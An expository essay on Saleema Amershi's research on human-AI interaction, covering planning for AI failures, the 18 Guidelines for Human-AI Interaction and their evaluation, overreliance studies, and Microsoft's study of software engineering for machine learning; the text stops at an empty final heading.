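# Saleema Amershi on designing AI that people can understand, correct and appropriately trust

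## Who Saleema Amershi is and why she says to plan for failure

Saleema Amershi is a computer scientist at Microsoft who works on artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. She studies how people can understand an AI system, correct it when it goes wrong and trust it only as much as is warranted. She led the group that wrote the 18 *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) and was first author of a study that same year of how Microsoft's software teams build machine learning into products. She now runs a team whose work includes Magentic-UI, a research tool for supervising AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps by using tools such as a web browser. Nearly all of this work is co-authored, but she has argued in her own name for the idea that connects it: some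 AI errors are unavoidable, so the people who build a system should plan for its failures before they build it.

### From tutoring systems to AI agents

Amershi grew up in Vancouver and started university planning to become a mathematics professor. In a podcast interview (Microsoft Research, 2020, episode 105), she describes her career as a series of attempts to make her own life easier. At the University of British Columbia she worked on intelligent tutoring systems, programs that adapt their teaching to the student. Experts had to tune each system's large probabilistic model by hand, so she took up machine learning to avoid the tuning. The machine-learning tools were hard to use, so she took up human-computer interaction (HCI) to build better ones. Microsoft's profile of her lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics and a master's in computer science from British Columbia,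 and a doctorate from the University of Washington. When she joined Microsoft Research, around 2013, she was the first HCI specialist its machine-learning group had hired, and she recalls that her colleagues took a while to understand why she was there.

Amershi's early research was on interactive machine learning. Ordinarily, specialists collect data, train a model and show the results to the people who will use it, then start another long round of work. Interactive machine learning lets users make a small correction, see its effect at once and correct again. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) reviewed a decade of such systems and argued that researchers should study the users as closely as the algorithms. One of their headings, "Users Are People, Not Oracles", is aimed at active learning, a technique in which the model picks the examples it is least sure of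 and asks a person to label them. Active learning needs fewer labels to reach a given accuracy, but when Maya Cakmak had people teach a robot this way, they found the stream of questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching.

Two systems in that review illustrate much of what she later argued. CueFlik let people train an image classifier by choosing examples. In a 2010 experiment, Amershi and her co-authors added undo, redo and a visual history of earlier models so that people could take back mistakes, and people trained better models in the same amount of time. One participant said that working without these features felt like typing with no backspace key. ManiMatrix, by another group, showed users a table of a classifier's right and wrong predictions and let them click to ask for fewer errors of one type in exchange for more of another.

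She later led Microsoft's Human-AI Experiences team, and at the time of the podcast she chaired the working group on human-AI interaction within Aether, the company's advisory body on responsible AI. Today she leads the Magentic team (short for "multi-agentic"), which builds AI agents and platforms where agents work with people and each other. She was a founding member of its parent lab, which joined Microsoft AI on September 14, 2026, according to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page. For example, Microsoft Research says that MagenticLite, released in 2026, works across the web browser and the files on a person's computer in a single workflow.

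### The argument

Amershi, who calls herself a practical person, defines responsible AI as how to design, develop and deploy systems that are fair, reliable, safe and trustworthy. She calls the problems "socio-technical", meaning that better data and better models alone won't solve them. Even a well-tuned model trained on a huge and diverse data set can cause harm if the person using it cannot understand it or take over when it fails.

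Amershi starts from the premise that a model simplifies the world, so it leaves out some of what determines the right answer. Training aims for a rule that works well overall and on new data, even if that rule gets some cases wrong. Errors therefore remain even when everyone has done their job. MIT CSAIL's abstract for her talk *Toward Responsible AI by Planning to Fail* calls such failures "inherent and unavoidable". She says teams should still debug and remove every error they can.

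The next premise is that designers can influence which errors remain. A system makes a false positive when it accepts something it should reject, and a false negative when it rejects something it should accept. Many systems compute a score and act when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold usually reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Where to set it depends on how much each error harms the person affected, which can't be determined by mathematics alone.

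Wherever the threshold is set, some errors will reach users. Amershi concludes that users need a way to notice errors and override the system, and that designers should list the likely failures in advance: false positives, false negatives, cases where the system is uncertain, and answers that are only partly right. Microsoft's *HAX Playbook* helps teams do this. A team answers a few questions about a planned product and gets a set of likely failures, along with advice on low-effort ways to simulate them before there is a working system to test. For *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook* (2021), which Amershi co-wrote, Hong, Fourney and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who worked on language products at one large technology firm. The practitioners often did not prototype at all, or prototyped only the cases where everything went well.

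She also counts it as a failure when a person expects more of a system than it can do, even if the model does nothing unusual. Her example is a doctor who overestimates a system that recommends treatments and relies on it too much. Researchers call this overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* points out that too little trust can also do harm, since people then ignore good advice.

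Overreliance is harder to measure than to define. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests in use, and the simplest compares how often people accept the system's suggestions with how often the suggestions are right. A doctor who accepts 95 of 100 suggestions when only 90 are right has accepted at least five wrong ones. But a doctor who accepts exactly 90 would pass this test even if some of those 90 were wrong. Stricter tests therefore treat right and wrong suggestions separately, and some also take into account whether the person would have got the answer right alone.

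Amershi deliberately says "failure" where people at Microsoft used to say responsible-AI "issues" or "problems". She thinks those words make the work a lower priority, whereas nobody wants to ship a product with a known failure. She also wants user needs to come first in technical decisions. She says the industry often does the reverse, building a technology and then adding an interface afterward. If users need an explanation to decide well, the team needs a model it can interpret, which rules out some algorithms before any training begins.

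Amershi answers two objections about bias, using the case of a hiring system that recommends fewer women for engineering jobs. One is that the system only reflects reality, and that correcting it would add the designers' own biases. She replies that a model cannot represent everything that makes someone a good hire, so its output is not reality, even if the gender gap in the industry is real. I think this answers the claim that the system only copies reality, but it leaves open which correction a company should make, and somebody still has to choose one.

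*(Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. This paragraph replaces it.)*

She answers two objections she hears about bias, using the example of a hiring system that recommends fewer women for engineering jobs. One is that the system only reflects reality, and that correcting it would add the designers' own biases. She replies that a model cannot represent everything that makes someone a good hire, so its output is not reality, even if the gender gap in the industry is real. Her reply answers the claim that the output is neutral, but it doesn't settle which correction a company should choose.

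The other objection is that AI is just math and so can't be wrong. Amershi grants that the math does what people tell it to do. But the system as a whole can still be wrong, because the math minimizes errors over a limited set of data and an interface then presents the result to a person who may misread it.

### A face login, with invented numbers

Amershi illustrates the choice between errors with a system that unlocks an account by recognizing a face. She gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the system receives 10,000 login attempts, 9,900 by the owner and 100 by other people.

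| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Owner locked out (false negatives) | 99 | 495 |
| Intruders admitted (false positives) | 5 | 1 |
| All errors | 104 | 496 |
| Accuracy | 98.96% | 95.04% |

The loose threshold makes about a fifth as many errors as the strict one. Amershi would still prefer the strict one, because letting a stranger into an account usually does far more harm than a failed login. The strict threshold causes 396 more lockouts and stops four more intruders, or 99 lockouts per intruder, so it is worth using only if one break-in is worse than 99 lockouts.

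That depends on what happens to owners after the device refuses them. With no other way in, an owner is locked out on one attempt in 20, perhaps when they need the device. With a PIN, each lockout delays them by perhaps five seconds, and 99 lockouts add up to about eight minutes. The backup makes the strict threshold acceptable, but it also gives an intruder a second thing to attack, and a PIN that is easy to guess would undo the gain in security.

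An owner also knows at once about a lockout and can fix it, but probably doesn't know when the device has admitted a stranger. The strict threshold therefore leads to more lockouts but fewer errors that the owner can't see.

### Preparing people for an imperfect assistant

If mismatched expectations are a failure, designers need a way to correct them. Amershi doubts that documentation will work, since nobody reads it, and suggests showing examples and giving people controls. She had helped test both in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019), which used a mock email inbox with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests and offered to add them to the calendar. The researchers made the assistant right only 50% of the time, because people in pretests expected about 75% and the experiment required a disappointing system.

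They tried three ways to prepare people. A gauge showed the assistant's 50% accuracy. A short explanation gave example sentences with the assistant's result for each. A slider let people choose between fewer detections, with some requests missed, and more detections, with some false alarms. The first study recruited 150 people and analyzed 116 after an attention check. People who saw the gauge expected accuracy between 11 and 12 percentage points lower than those who did not, though their estimates were still well above the true figure. The explanation raised people's sense of understanding, and the slider raised their sense of control.

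The second study recruited 400 people, analyzed 325, and had them handle 20 emails. Everyone's assistant got ten right and ten wrong, but one version made eight false positives and two false negatives, while the other made two false positives and eight false negatives. People rated the version with more false positives about 13 points more accurate, and their acceptance of it averaged 5.65 on a seven-point scale, against 5.12 for the other. The researchers had expected the reverse, as practitioners commonly assumed. Kocielnik and his co-authors attributed the result to how much work each error creates, since a user can ignore a wrong highlight but has to find and schedule a missed meeting by hand. Their counts also imply that the inbox with more false positives held 7 genuine requests and the other held 13, so the second group had more scheduling to do, which may account for part of the gap.

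Preparation helped only with the less popular version, where acceptance averaged 5.23 among people who saw one of the three methods and 4.56 among people who saw none. Individually, the slider had a significant effect, the gauge had a weak one and the explanation had no detectable effect, but groups of around 20 people are too small to rank the methods with much confidence. The assistant's errors depended on the version each person was randomly assigned, so the slider apparently changed how people felt about the assistant but not what it did. None of the methods made people more accurate or faster at the task. The experiment showed that designers can make people more content with a flawed assistant, but not that they can get people to rely on it appropriately.

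A newer study of language models had similar results. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six models to use, after a page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. People who read the page that oversold the model rated it higher before using it, and after three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the work depended on the model, not the description. People's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, with no detectable link to how well they had done. Morabito and colleagues caution that when the task is to accept or reject advice, a change in trust alters the result almost by definition, which matters for Amershi's doctor.

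*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 2,610 people, some of whom saw a banner above the chat warning that the AI was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with and flatter its users. The explicit warnings made people see the AI as less objective but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them, so telling people about a weakness is evidently not enough to protect them from it.

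### What changes when models get much better

An assistant that is wrong half the time belongs to 2019, but the argument also applies to far more accurate systems as long as they still make some errors, as face recognition does. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* documentation puts the chance that a random stranger can unlock a device at less than 0.001%, a thousandth of the rate in the strict example above. Microsoft still offers a fingerprint and a PIN as alternatives. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that, in tests by the US standards agency NIST, an algorithm slightly better than the middle of the field missed 1.08% of true matches when its threshold allowed one false match in a million. Those tests used border photographs rather than phone logins, but the same rate over 9,900 attempts would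 mean about 107 lockouts.

The premise has limits, because a system could avoid errors entirely when the input fully determines the answer, as when a program adds two numbers. But with a face in bad light, a patient's record or a vaguely worded request, some of the information needed to determine the answer is missing.

The remedy is more doubtful than the premise, since it needs users who notice errors, and good performance gives them reasons to stop looking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts inattention that comes from trust as a form of overreliance, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) set out to test whether people accept more wrong recommendations when their trust is high. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system gives 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them wrong, and its users catch 80% of the errors. They stop 800, and 200 get through. A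 better system makes only 100 errors, but its users have relaxed and catch 20%, so they stop 20 and 80 get through. The better system is still safer, but the number of errors that get through falls by only 60%, while the number the system makes falls by 90%.

In Amershi's view, people and machines work well together when they make different mistakes, so that each can make up for the other's. As models improve, the remaining errors may increasingly be ones that users would also have made, and an override button is little help to users who don't notice an error.

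## Designing and checking an interface with the 18 guidelines

An interface needs more than an override button when the AI behind it makes mistakes. For more than 20 years, researchers had published advice on what else to include, but it was scattered across conference papers, blog posts and companies' internal documents. In *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, Microsoft's announcement of the research, Amershi said that designers had no unified set of guidelines and that her team had set out to create and validate one. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) condensed the advice into 18 guidelines in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. The guidelines are for AI-infused systems, their term for products with AI features that users interact with directly.

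The table lists all 18 guidelines by the stage of use when each mainly applies. The examples are for an imaginary email program that sorts new mail into two folders, Important and Other.

| Stage | Guideline | Example in the email filter |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Make clear what the system can do | A welcome note explains that the filter sorts mail and never deletes it |
| | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | The note adds that about one message in 20 lands in the wrong folder |
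| During interaction | 3. Time services based on context | Alerts wait until the user has finished a presentation |
| | 4. Show contextually relevant information | Mail about the next meeting moves to the top |
| | 5. Match relevant social norms | The second folder has a polite name |
| | 6. Mitigate social biases | Senders with foreign names don't rank lower |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation | One click sorts mail that the filter skipped |
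| | 8. Support efficient dismissal | One click hides the sorted view |
| | 9. Support efficient correction | One drag moves a misfiled message |
| | 10. Scope services when in doubt | Doubtful messages stay in Important |
| | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | A label reads "You usually answer this sender" |
| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions | The search box offers the last few searches |
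| | 13. Learn from user behavior | Senders whose mail the user always opens move up |
| | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | The filter reclassifies a few senders at a time |
| | 15. Encourage granular feedback | Each message has an "important" button |
| | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | After a click, a note says that similar mail will go to Important |
| | 17. Provide global controls | A settings page lists senders who always count as important |
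| | 18. Notify users about changes | A notice appears when an update changes the sorting |

Some of the guidelines are easy to mix up. Guideline 1 is about which jobs the filter does, and guideline 2 is about how often it gets them wrong. Guideline 11 also involves explaining, but only after the filter has acted. Guideline 3 covers when something appears, while guideline 4 covers what appears. Guideline 4 depends on what the user is doing now, guideline 12 on what the user did recently, and guideline 13 on preferences the system has learned over time. Guideline 15 covers a user's opinion on one message, and guideline 17 covers a rule the user sets for all messages.

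When the team tested an earlier wording, people confused guideline 1 with 11 eight times, 12 with 13 seven times, 15 with 17 six times and 1 with 2 five times. The team rewrote nine guidelines and asked 11 experts to compare the versions. The experts preferred the new wording for all but guideline 15. The team kept the new wording of 15 anyway because most of the experts could now easily tell it from 17. Ten of the 11 agreed that guidelines 1 and 2 mean different things, but five still found them hard to tell apart.

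### From 168 recommendations to 18

The team began with 168 candidate recommendations from research papers, articles about AI design, and guidelines from inside and outside Microsoft. Three members grouped them into 35 concepts, then narrowed those to 20 by removing the ones that seemed too vague, too specific or not particular to AI. They cut "build trust" because it was too vague to design for directly, "establish that the bot is not human" because it applied to only one kind of product, and "display output effectively" because it applies to any software.

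Eleven team members then tried the 20 guidelines on 13 AI products and features. They folded advice about handing a task back to a person into guideline 10, and advice about privacy settings into guideline 17. They dropped "be especially conservative in the beginning", which matters to engineers building a model but is hard to see on a screen. They also banned conjunctions so that an evaluator could judge one thing at a time. This split a single rule about invoking, correcting and dismissing a service into guidelines 7, 8 and 9. These changes left 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to principles that co-author Eric Horvitz had published in 1999.

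### Inspecting an email filter

The guidelines suit heuristic evaluation, an inexpensive usability test in which evaluators inspect an interface against a list of guidelines. Evaluators normally look only for violations, but Amershi and her co-authors also had them look for applications, places where a product follows a guideline. They aimed for two or three evaluators per product, which the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen recommends when the evaluators know both the product and usability testing.

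An evaluator picks one feature, such as the email filter, and goes through the guidelines one at a time, first deciding whether each applies. "Does not apply" should be used only when a guideline is irrelevant, as guideline 3 might be for a filter that never sends alerts. In 73 answers in the team's own study, evaluators mistakenly chose it because they couldn't find an example. If the guideline applies, the evaluator uses the feature, records examples and rates each one on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied", with a reason. The study stopped there, but a product team would go on to choose a fix.

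| Guideline | Finding | Rating | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The phone buzzes for mail in Other | Clearly violated | Send alerts only for Important |
| 9 | One drag moves a misfiled message | Clearly applied | None needed |
| 10 | Doubtful messages go to Other | Violated | Leave them in Important |
| 11 | A help page lists the factors but not how much each one counts | Violated | Show the main reason beside each message |
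| 14 | Nothing changes during an hour's use | No rating yet | Look again after a few weeks |

The findings on guidelines 3 and 11 come from complaints that participants made about real email products, and the others are invented. A team might fix the problem under guideline 10 first, because someone who misses a message from a hospital could lose an appointment, while a newsletter in the wrong folder wastes a second or two. The fix works if ten messages in 100 are doubtful, but if 50 are, the Important folder fills up and the filter is no longer useful. The fix for guideline 11 needs a model that can supply the true reason, since a plausible but false one would mislead people about when the filter is likely to fail. Microsoft warns against using the guidelines as a simple checklist because applying them takes judgments like these.

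### The test on 20 products

Amershi and colleagues had 49 practitioners, mostly researchers and designers, inspect 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories such as navigation, music recommendation and voice assistants. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the team counted 785 examples: 313 applications of the guidelines, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 answers of "does not apply". The more meaningful total is 679, since a "does not apply" answer is hardly an example. Violations made up 47% of the 590 examples rated as either applications or violations.

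Guideline 11, on explaining why the system acted, was among the guidelines most often violated and least often marked "does not apply". People could imagine a useful explanation in most products but often couldn't find one. One navigation app labeled its suggestion the "best route" without showing what made it best. Amershi and colleagues point out that some companies have reasons to withhold explanations, since website owners could exploit an explanation of a search engine's rankings.

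Participants rated guidelines 5 and 6, on social norms and bias, the least clear and often marked them as not applicable, sometimes for products in which other people found violations. One participant thought a navigation app couldn't be biased "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another noticed that a navigation app had no setting for walking speed, as if every user were healthy. The result of an inspection therefore depends on who does it. Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson (2019), in an article also titled *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, advise teams to include people who can notice problems that their teammates would miss.

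Amershi and colleagues also contradict themselves in the 2019 paper. They write that participants found at least one application or violation of every guideline in every product category, but then report that nobody found an instance of guideline 10 in the two social networks or of guideline 14 in the two activity trackers. Eighteen guidelines and ten categories make 180 combinations, so at most 178 had an example. The error barely affects the case that the guidelines apply widely, but the likely reason for the gaps is more important. Some participants said they couldn't judge these two guidelines in a single session or without knowing how the algorithm worked, and an hour's inspection is a poor way to find out how a product changes over months.

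The study tested whether the guidelines were relevant and clearly worded. The relevance test was fairly easy to pass, because the team told participants to look for examples of each guideline and offered them up to $20 extra for examples with screenshots. The team didn't compare its list with an older one, such as Nielsen's ten general usability heuristics, to see whether the new list caught problems that the old one missed. The study also didn't measure whether users are better off with a product that follows the guidelines.

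### Do users benefit?

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023), Li, Vorvoreanu and two colleagues, including Amershi, tested whether following the guidelines affects users. In a factorial survey, people read short descriptions that differ in controlled ways and then answer questions about them. The researchers ran 18 of these surveys, one per guideline. Each participant read about two fictional office products, Kelso and Ione, one of which followed the guideline while the other violated it. Some participants read that both products worked well "most of the time", and others that they did so only "sometimes".

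The researchers collected 1,300 responses from paid online workers in the United States. They discarded the surveys for guidelines 2 and 16, because their descriptions had failed to convey the intended difference, and dropped people who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 1,043 participants, 904 (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline. Support was highest for guideline 11 (64 of 65 people). It was lowest for guideline 4 (40 of 66) because some people worried about their privacy or about options the product might hide from them. In the surveys about an email filter, 58 of 65 people wanted to be able to list their important contacts (guideline 17), and 61 of 68 wanted a notice when the sorting changed (guideline 18).

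These are preferences about products that nobody used. In several surveys, the product that violated the guideline lacked a handy feature with no apparent drawback, such as a button to dismiss suggestions, so it is unsurprising that people wanted the feature. The survey on guideline 5 was a fairer test because it compared a writing assistant that said "Consider using..." with one that said "You made a mistake." Of 69 people, 51 chose the polite one, but 13 of the other 18 liked the blunt tone, which some took as a sign of confidence.

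The most worrying result comes from the survey on guideline 11, in which people read that an explanation was available but weren't shown one, and still said they would trust the product more. Li and her co-authors warn that people may trust a system too much just because it offers an explanation, even an uninformative one. None of the surveys tested whether the guidelines lead to appropriate reliance.

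One of the failed surveys suggests that wording can satisfy an expert evaluator and still convey almost nothing to ordinary users. To test guideline 2, the researchers had one product offer "designs you might like" and the other "designs you will like". Of 60 people, 22 couldn't tell the two descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but didn't connect it with how well the product worked. Yet an expert evaluator in the 2019 study had rated a similar hedge, a music service's "we think you'll like", as a clear application of guideline 2, and the paper uses it to illustrate the guideline.

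The averages also hide differences between users. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed data from 1,016 of the participants by five aspects of how people approach technology, including attitude to risk and confidence with computers, and found 112 patterns that the overall results had not shown.

### Limits and later revisions

Amershi and colleagues recruited participants for their 2019 study through mailing lists at one large software company. They note that 11 of the 49 were interns from universities and argue that company values were unlikely to affect ratings of how clear a guideline is. They concede other limits. They chose guidelines that an evaluator can check on a screen, they expect high-risk uses such as robot-assisted surgery to need their own rules, and they say the set only begins to deal with ethics. A system could follow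 the guidelines on norms and bias and still damage people's livelihoods.

The work was careful by industry standards. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) found that Microsoft's set was smaller than Google's or Apple's and was the only one whose developers explained how they had made and tested it. The sets may share a limit, in that they apply only once a team has decided what to build. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) found that people who work with Google's guidebook wanted more help with early ideas and with choosing the right problem. Likewise, inspecting the email filter wouldn't reveal that its users would rather receive less email.

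*Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) raises a newer objection, that existing guidelines, including Microsoft's, overlook systems that produce things such as text and images instead of classifying their input. If the email program starts to write replies, users still need to dismiss a bad draft or correct a flawed one, so guidelines 8 and 9 still apply. But correcting a draft takes more work than correcting the filter, which only required dragging a message to another folder. Users have to read the whole draft to find a wrong date, and the 18 guidelines offer little help with that.

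The guidelines are still cited and adapted. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) presents them alongside guidance from Apple and Google, and *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) adapts the approach to AI agents. Its authors coded 106 papers, drew up 15 candidate principles under four stages of interaction and tested them with an adapted heuristic evaluation. They removed one because it concerned the design process rather than the agent's behavior, and applied the remaining 14 to nine real agents. Three of the authors did the validation themselves, so it is evidence only that the principles can expose problems. It is still unknown, as it was in 2019, whether fixing those problems helps users.

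### How Microsoft uses them

Microsoft's internal rules also recommend the guidelines but do not require teams to follow them. The second version of the *Responsible AI Standard*, which Microsoft (2022) published that June, recommends them three times: to support human oversight, to make systems understandable to people who make decisions with them, and to manage failures.

The requirements are in some ways more demanding. Teams must identify predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives, and build a fallback for harmful ones they can't prevent by design. They must also help the people overseeing a system understand when and how to override it and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must then test a nearly finished version in realistic conditions to evaluate whether those people can do their job. An inspection against the 18 guidelines wouldn't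 satisfy that last requirement, because it involves no users.

The Standard also requires teams to tell people that they are dealing with an AI when a system imitates human interaction, unless it is obvious. The 2019 team had cut this idea as too specific. In its reference guide to the Standard, Microsoft credits the guidelines with showing how to put principles such as transparency into the interface as well as the documentation, and with making clear that planning for failures is important.

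Designers can't do all this by themselves. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) examined 65 recommendations about interfaces and concluded that designers can't carry them out without knowing details of how the model works. In 2019, Amershi and colleagues had already called for research on how designers and model developers could apply the guidelines together.

Microsoft's HAX Toolkit (short for "human-AI experience") has four parts, according to *New toolkit aims to help teams create responsible human-AI experiences*. The first is the guidelines themselves. The second, the HAX Workbook, helps a team decide which guidelines matter most for its product and what resources it will need to implement them. The third is a library of design patterns that offers several ways to apply a guideline, since teams had struggled to choose one. The fourth, the Playbook, helps teams plan for failures.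 Teams can export the failures it lists to their project-tracking tools, so that someone has to fix or test each one before release. Microsoft describes the Playbook as a preview that covers only language products such as chatbots and text prediction.

Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* explains that the company built the Playbook after seeing teams discover interaction problems late, when they took more work to fix. The company developed the Workbook with more than 40 practitioners because the guidelines take less work to apply when people from every discipline on a team plan for them early. The guidelines affect what data a team should collect and how it should train its models. To label an email "You usually answer this sender", for instance, the program needs a record of the user's replies and a model that uses it.

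## Building the machine-learning system behind the interface

In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) studied how Microsoft's software teams collect data, train models and keep both up to date. The paper, which other teams can use as a guide, divides the work into nine stages. The examples here again use the imaginary email filter.

| Stage | What the team does | Example in the email filter |
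|---|---|---|
| Model requirements | Decides which features machine learning can handle and what type of model suits them | Picks a model that can give its reasons |
| Data collection | Finds existing data or gathers its own | Asks volunteers for their mail and reply records |
| Data cleaning | Removes inaccurate or noisy records | Deletes automatic out-of-office replies |
| Data labeling | Attaches the right answer to each record | Volunteers mark each message Important or Other |
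| Feature engineering | Selects the information the model will use | Counts how often a user answers each sender |
| Model training | Fits the model to the labeled data | The model learns how much each factor counts |
| Model evaluation | Tests the model on data kept aside | Counts the misfiled messages among 1,000 new ones |
| Model deployment | Puts the model into the product | Releases the filter |
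| Model monitoring | Watches for errors in real use | Tracks how often users move messages |

Teams rarely go through the stages once and in order. Training often leads back to feature engineering, and evaluation or monitoring can lead back to any earlier stage. Suppose all the volunteers were office workers, and monitoring shows that students keep moving their professors' messages to Important. Training again on the same data wouldn't help, because it contains hardly any such messages. The team has to collect, clean and label mail from students, then retrain the model and test it again. If one model can't serve both groups, the team has to revisit the requirements. Much of the work is experiment, because nobody can know in advance which data and model will be good enough.

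### What practitioners found hard

The researchers interviewed 14 people, mostly in senior positions, and then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of Microsoft's internal mailing lists on AI and machine learning. They received 551 responses. The paper reports a response rate of 13.6%, but 551 out of 4,195 is about 13.1%. It also calls all the respondents software engineers, although only 32% had that job and 42% worked in data and applied science.

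Respondents described their challenges in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and ranked them by frequency in three groups of increasing experience with AI, 308 people in all. Some of the ranks were:

| Challenge | Least experience | Middle | Most experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data availability, collection, cleaning and management | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
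| Integrating AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Model evolution, evaluation and deployment | 15 | 6 | 4 |

A new team should therefore probably spend on training first and on tools and automated deployment later, and expect data problems throughout. But the survey compared different people at a single point in time. Amershi and colleagues think the experienced people probably had harder tasks, which would change the rankings even if nobody had learned anything.

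### Three differences from ordinary software

Data are harder to manage than code. Programmers have good tools for recording every version of a program, but in 2019 they had nothing comparable for data, whose layout could change many times a day. When accuracy drops, a team may not know which data the model was trained on. One respondent's team tags each model with the data used to train it, and each data set with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it.

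Models are also harder to adapt and reuse than ordinary code, which a programmer can copy and edit. A trained model consists of an algorithm and a large set of numbers learned from data, and nobody can usefully edit those numbers by hand. Converting the email filter from English to French might take new data, retraining or a different model, and many software teams lack the skills for that.

The last difference is component entanglement, which means that machine-learned parts of one system affect each other's performance even when their code is separate. Software companies usually give each component to its own team and let the teams work independently. This approach fails with entangled models because improving one part can make the whole product worse.

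Suppose a voice assistant receives 100 requests, and its speech recognizer gets 90 right. The next component, which works out what the user wants, has learned the recognizer's usual mistakes and repairs 6 of the 10 errors, so the assistant gets 96 right. The team then installs a new recognizer that gets 94 right. Its 6 errors differ from those the next component learned to repair, so that component fixes only 1 of them and the assistant now gets 95 right.

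The recognizer's developers would report a four-point gain, and only a test of the whole assistant would reveal the one-point loss. The new recognizer may still be worth having. If the team retrains the next component until it again repairs six errors in ten, the assistant will get between 97 and 98 requests right, but the two groups of developers have to release their changes together.

### Entanglement in a real system

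Two of the paper's co-authors, Besmira Nushi and Ece Kamar, had already measured the effect in a program that writes captions for pictures. One component lists the things and activities it detects in a picture, a second writes possible captions from that list without seeing the picture, and a third picks the best caption. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues paid online workers to correct one component's output by hand, which simulated a better component without the need to build it. They then ran the rest of the program as usual on 1,000 pictures.

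Without corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the list of objects raised that to 69.1%, but correcting the list of activities lowered it to 57.1%. The drop was only seven pictures and could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that near-perfect detection of activities did not improve the captions. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After people fixed the list, the caption got worse, because the writing component gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and mentioned a person instead.

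Corrections to the component that picks the caption helped most, raising the share to 73.6%, although the designers had assumed that the detector was the best part to improve. Corrections to all three components raised the share to 86.9%. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, which is cheap if it stops a team from spending months on the wrong component.

A team can also check an update for new errors before releasing it. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, describe a finance department that scans receipts for fake company names such as "G00gle", spelled with zeros. A new text reader may be more accurate overall but turn the zeros into letters, so the fraud check misses the fake. The researchers propose measuring the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right,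 and the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made.

Suppose the old recognizer in the voice example had correctly handled all six requests that the new one gets wrong. Although the new one keeps 84 of the old one's 90 right answers, or 93%, all six of its errors are new to the next component. Even retraining on identical data can introduce new errors. When Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models that differed only in random settings, the second model got wrong, on average, about 5.5% of the cases the first had got right. Guideline 14, on updating cautiously, applies to a product's developers as much as to its users.

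### Scoring a team's practices

The 2019 paper also offers a maturity index for teams to rate their own work at any of the nine stages. Members rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that the team has goals for the stage, works consistently, documents its practices, automates the work, measures how well it does and keeps improving. The index is the average of these six ratings. A team that rates its data labeling 4, 4, 2, 3, 2 and 3 scores 3.0, as does a team with six 3s. The separate ratings are more useful than the average because they show that the first team should work on its documentation and measurement.

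The researchers checked the index by comparing it with respondents' ratings of how effective their team was at the same stage. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked everyone in the same order. But the same people gave both ratings, and someone who thinks well of their team will tend to rate it highly on both. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure to compare the index with. A high score shows that a team believes it works well, but it is weak evidence that the team's product works well.

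### Where users' corrections come in

The workflow supports user corrections through monitoring. When someone drags a misfiled message to the correct folder, the team learns of an error and gets a new label for the next round of training. This works only if the program records the move and the team can add it to the training data. The evidence is also one-sided, because users may leave a misfiled message in place simply because they haven't noticed it.

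None of the nine stages covers how a user learns of an error or what the user can do until the next version arrives. Amershi's view that user needs should drive technical choices would fit in the first stage, but the paper describes that stage mainly as a choice of features and models. It also puts fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics outside its scope, while noting that Microsoft asked all its teams to follow principles on them. A team could therefore give itself the highest rating at every stage even if its filter ranked senders with foreign names lower. To catch this problem, the team would have to decide at the requirements stage which errors do the most harm, then count errors separately for different groups of senders during evaluation.

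### Other organizations

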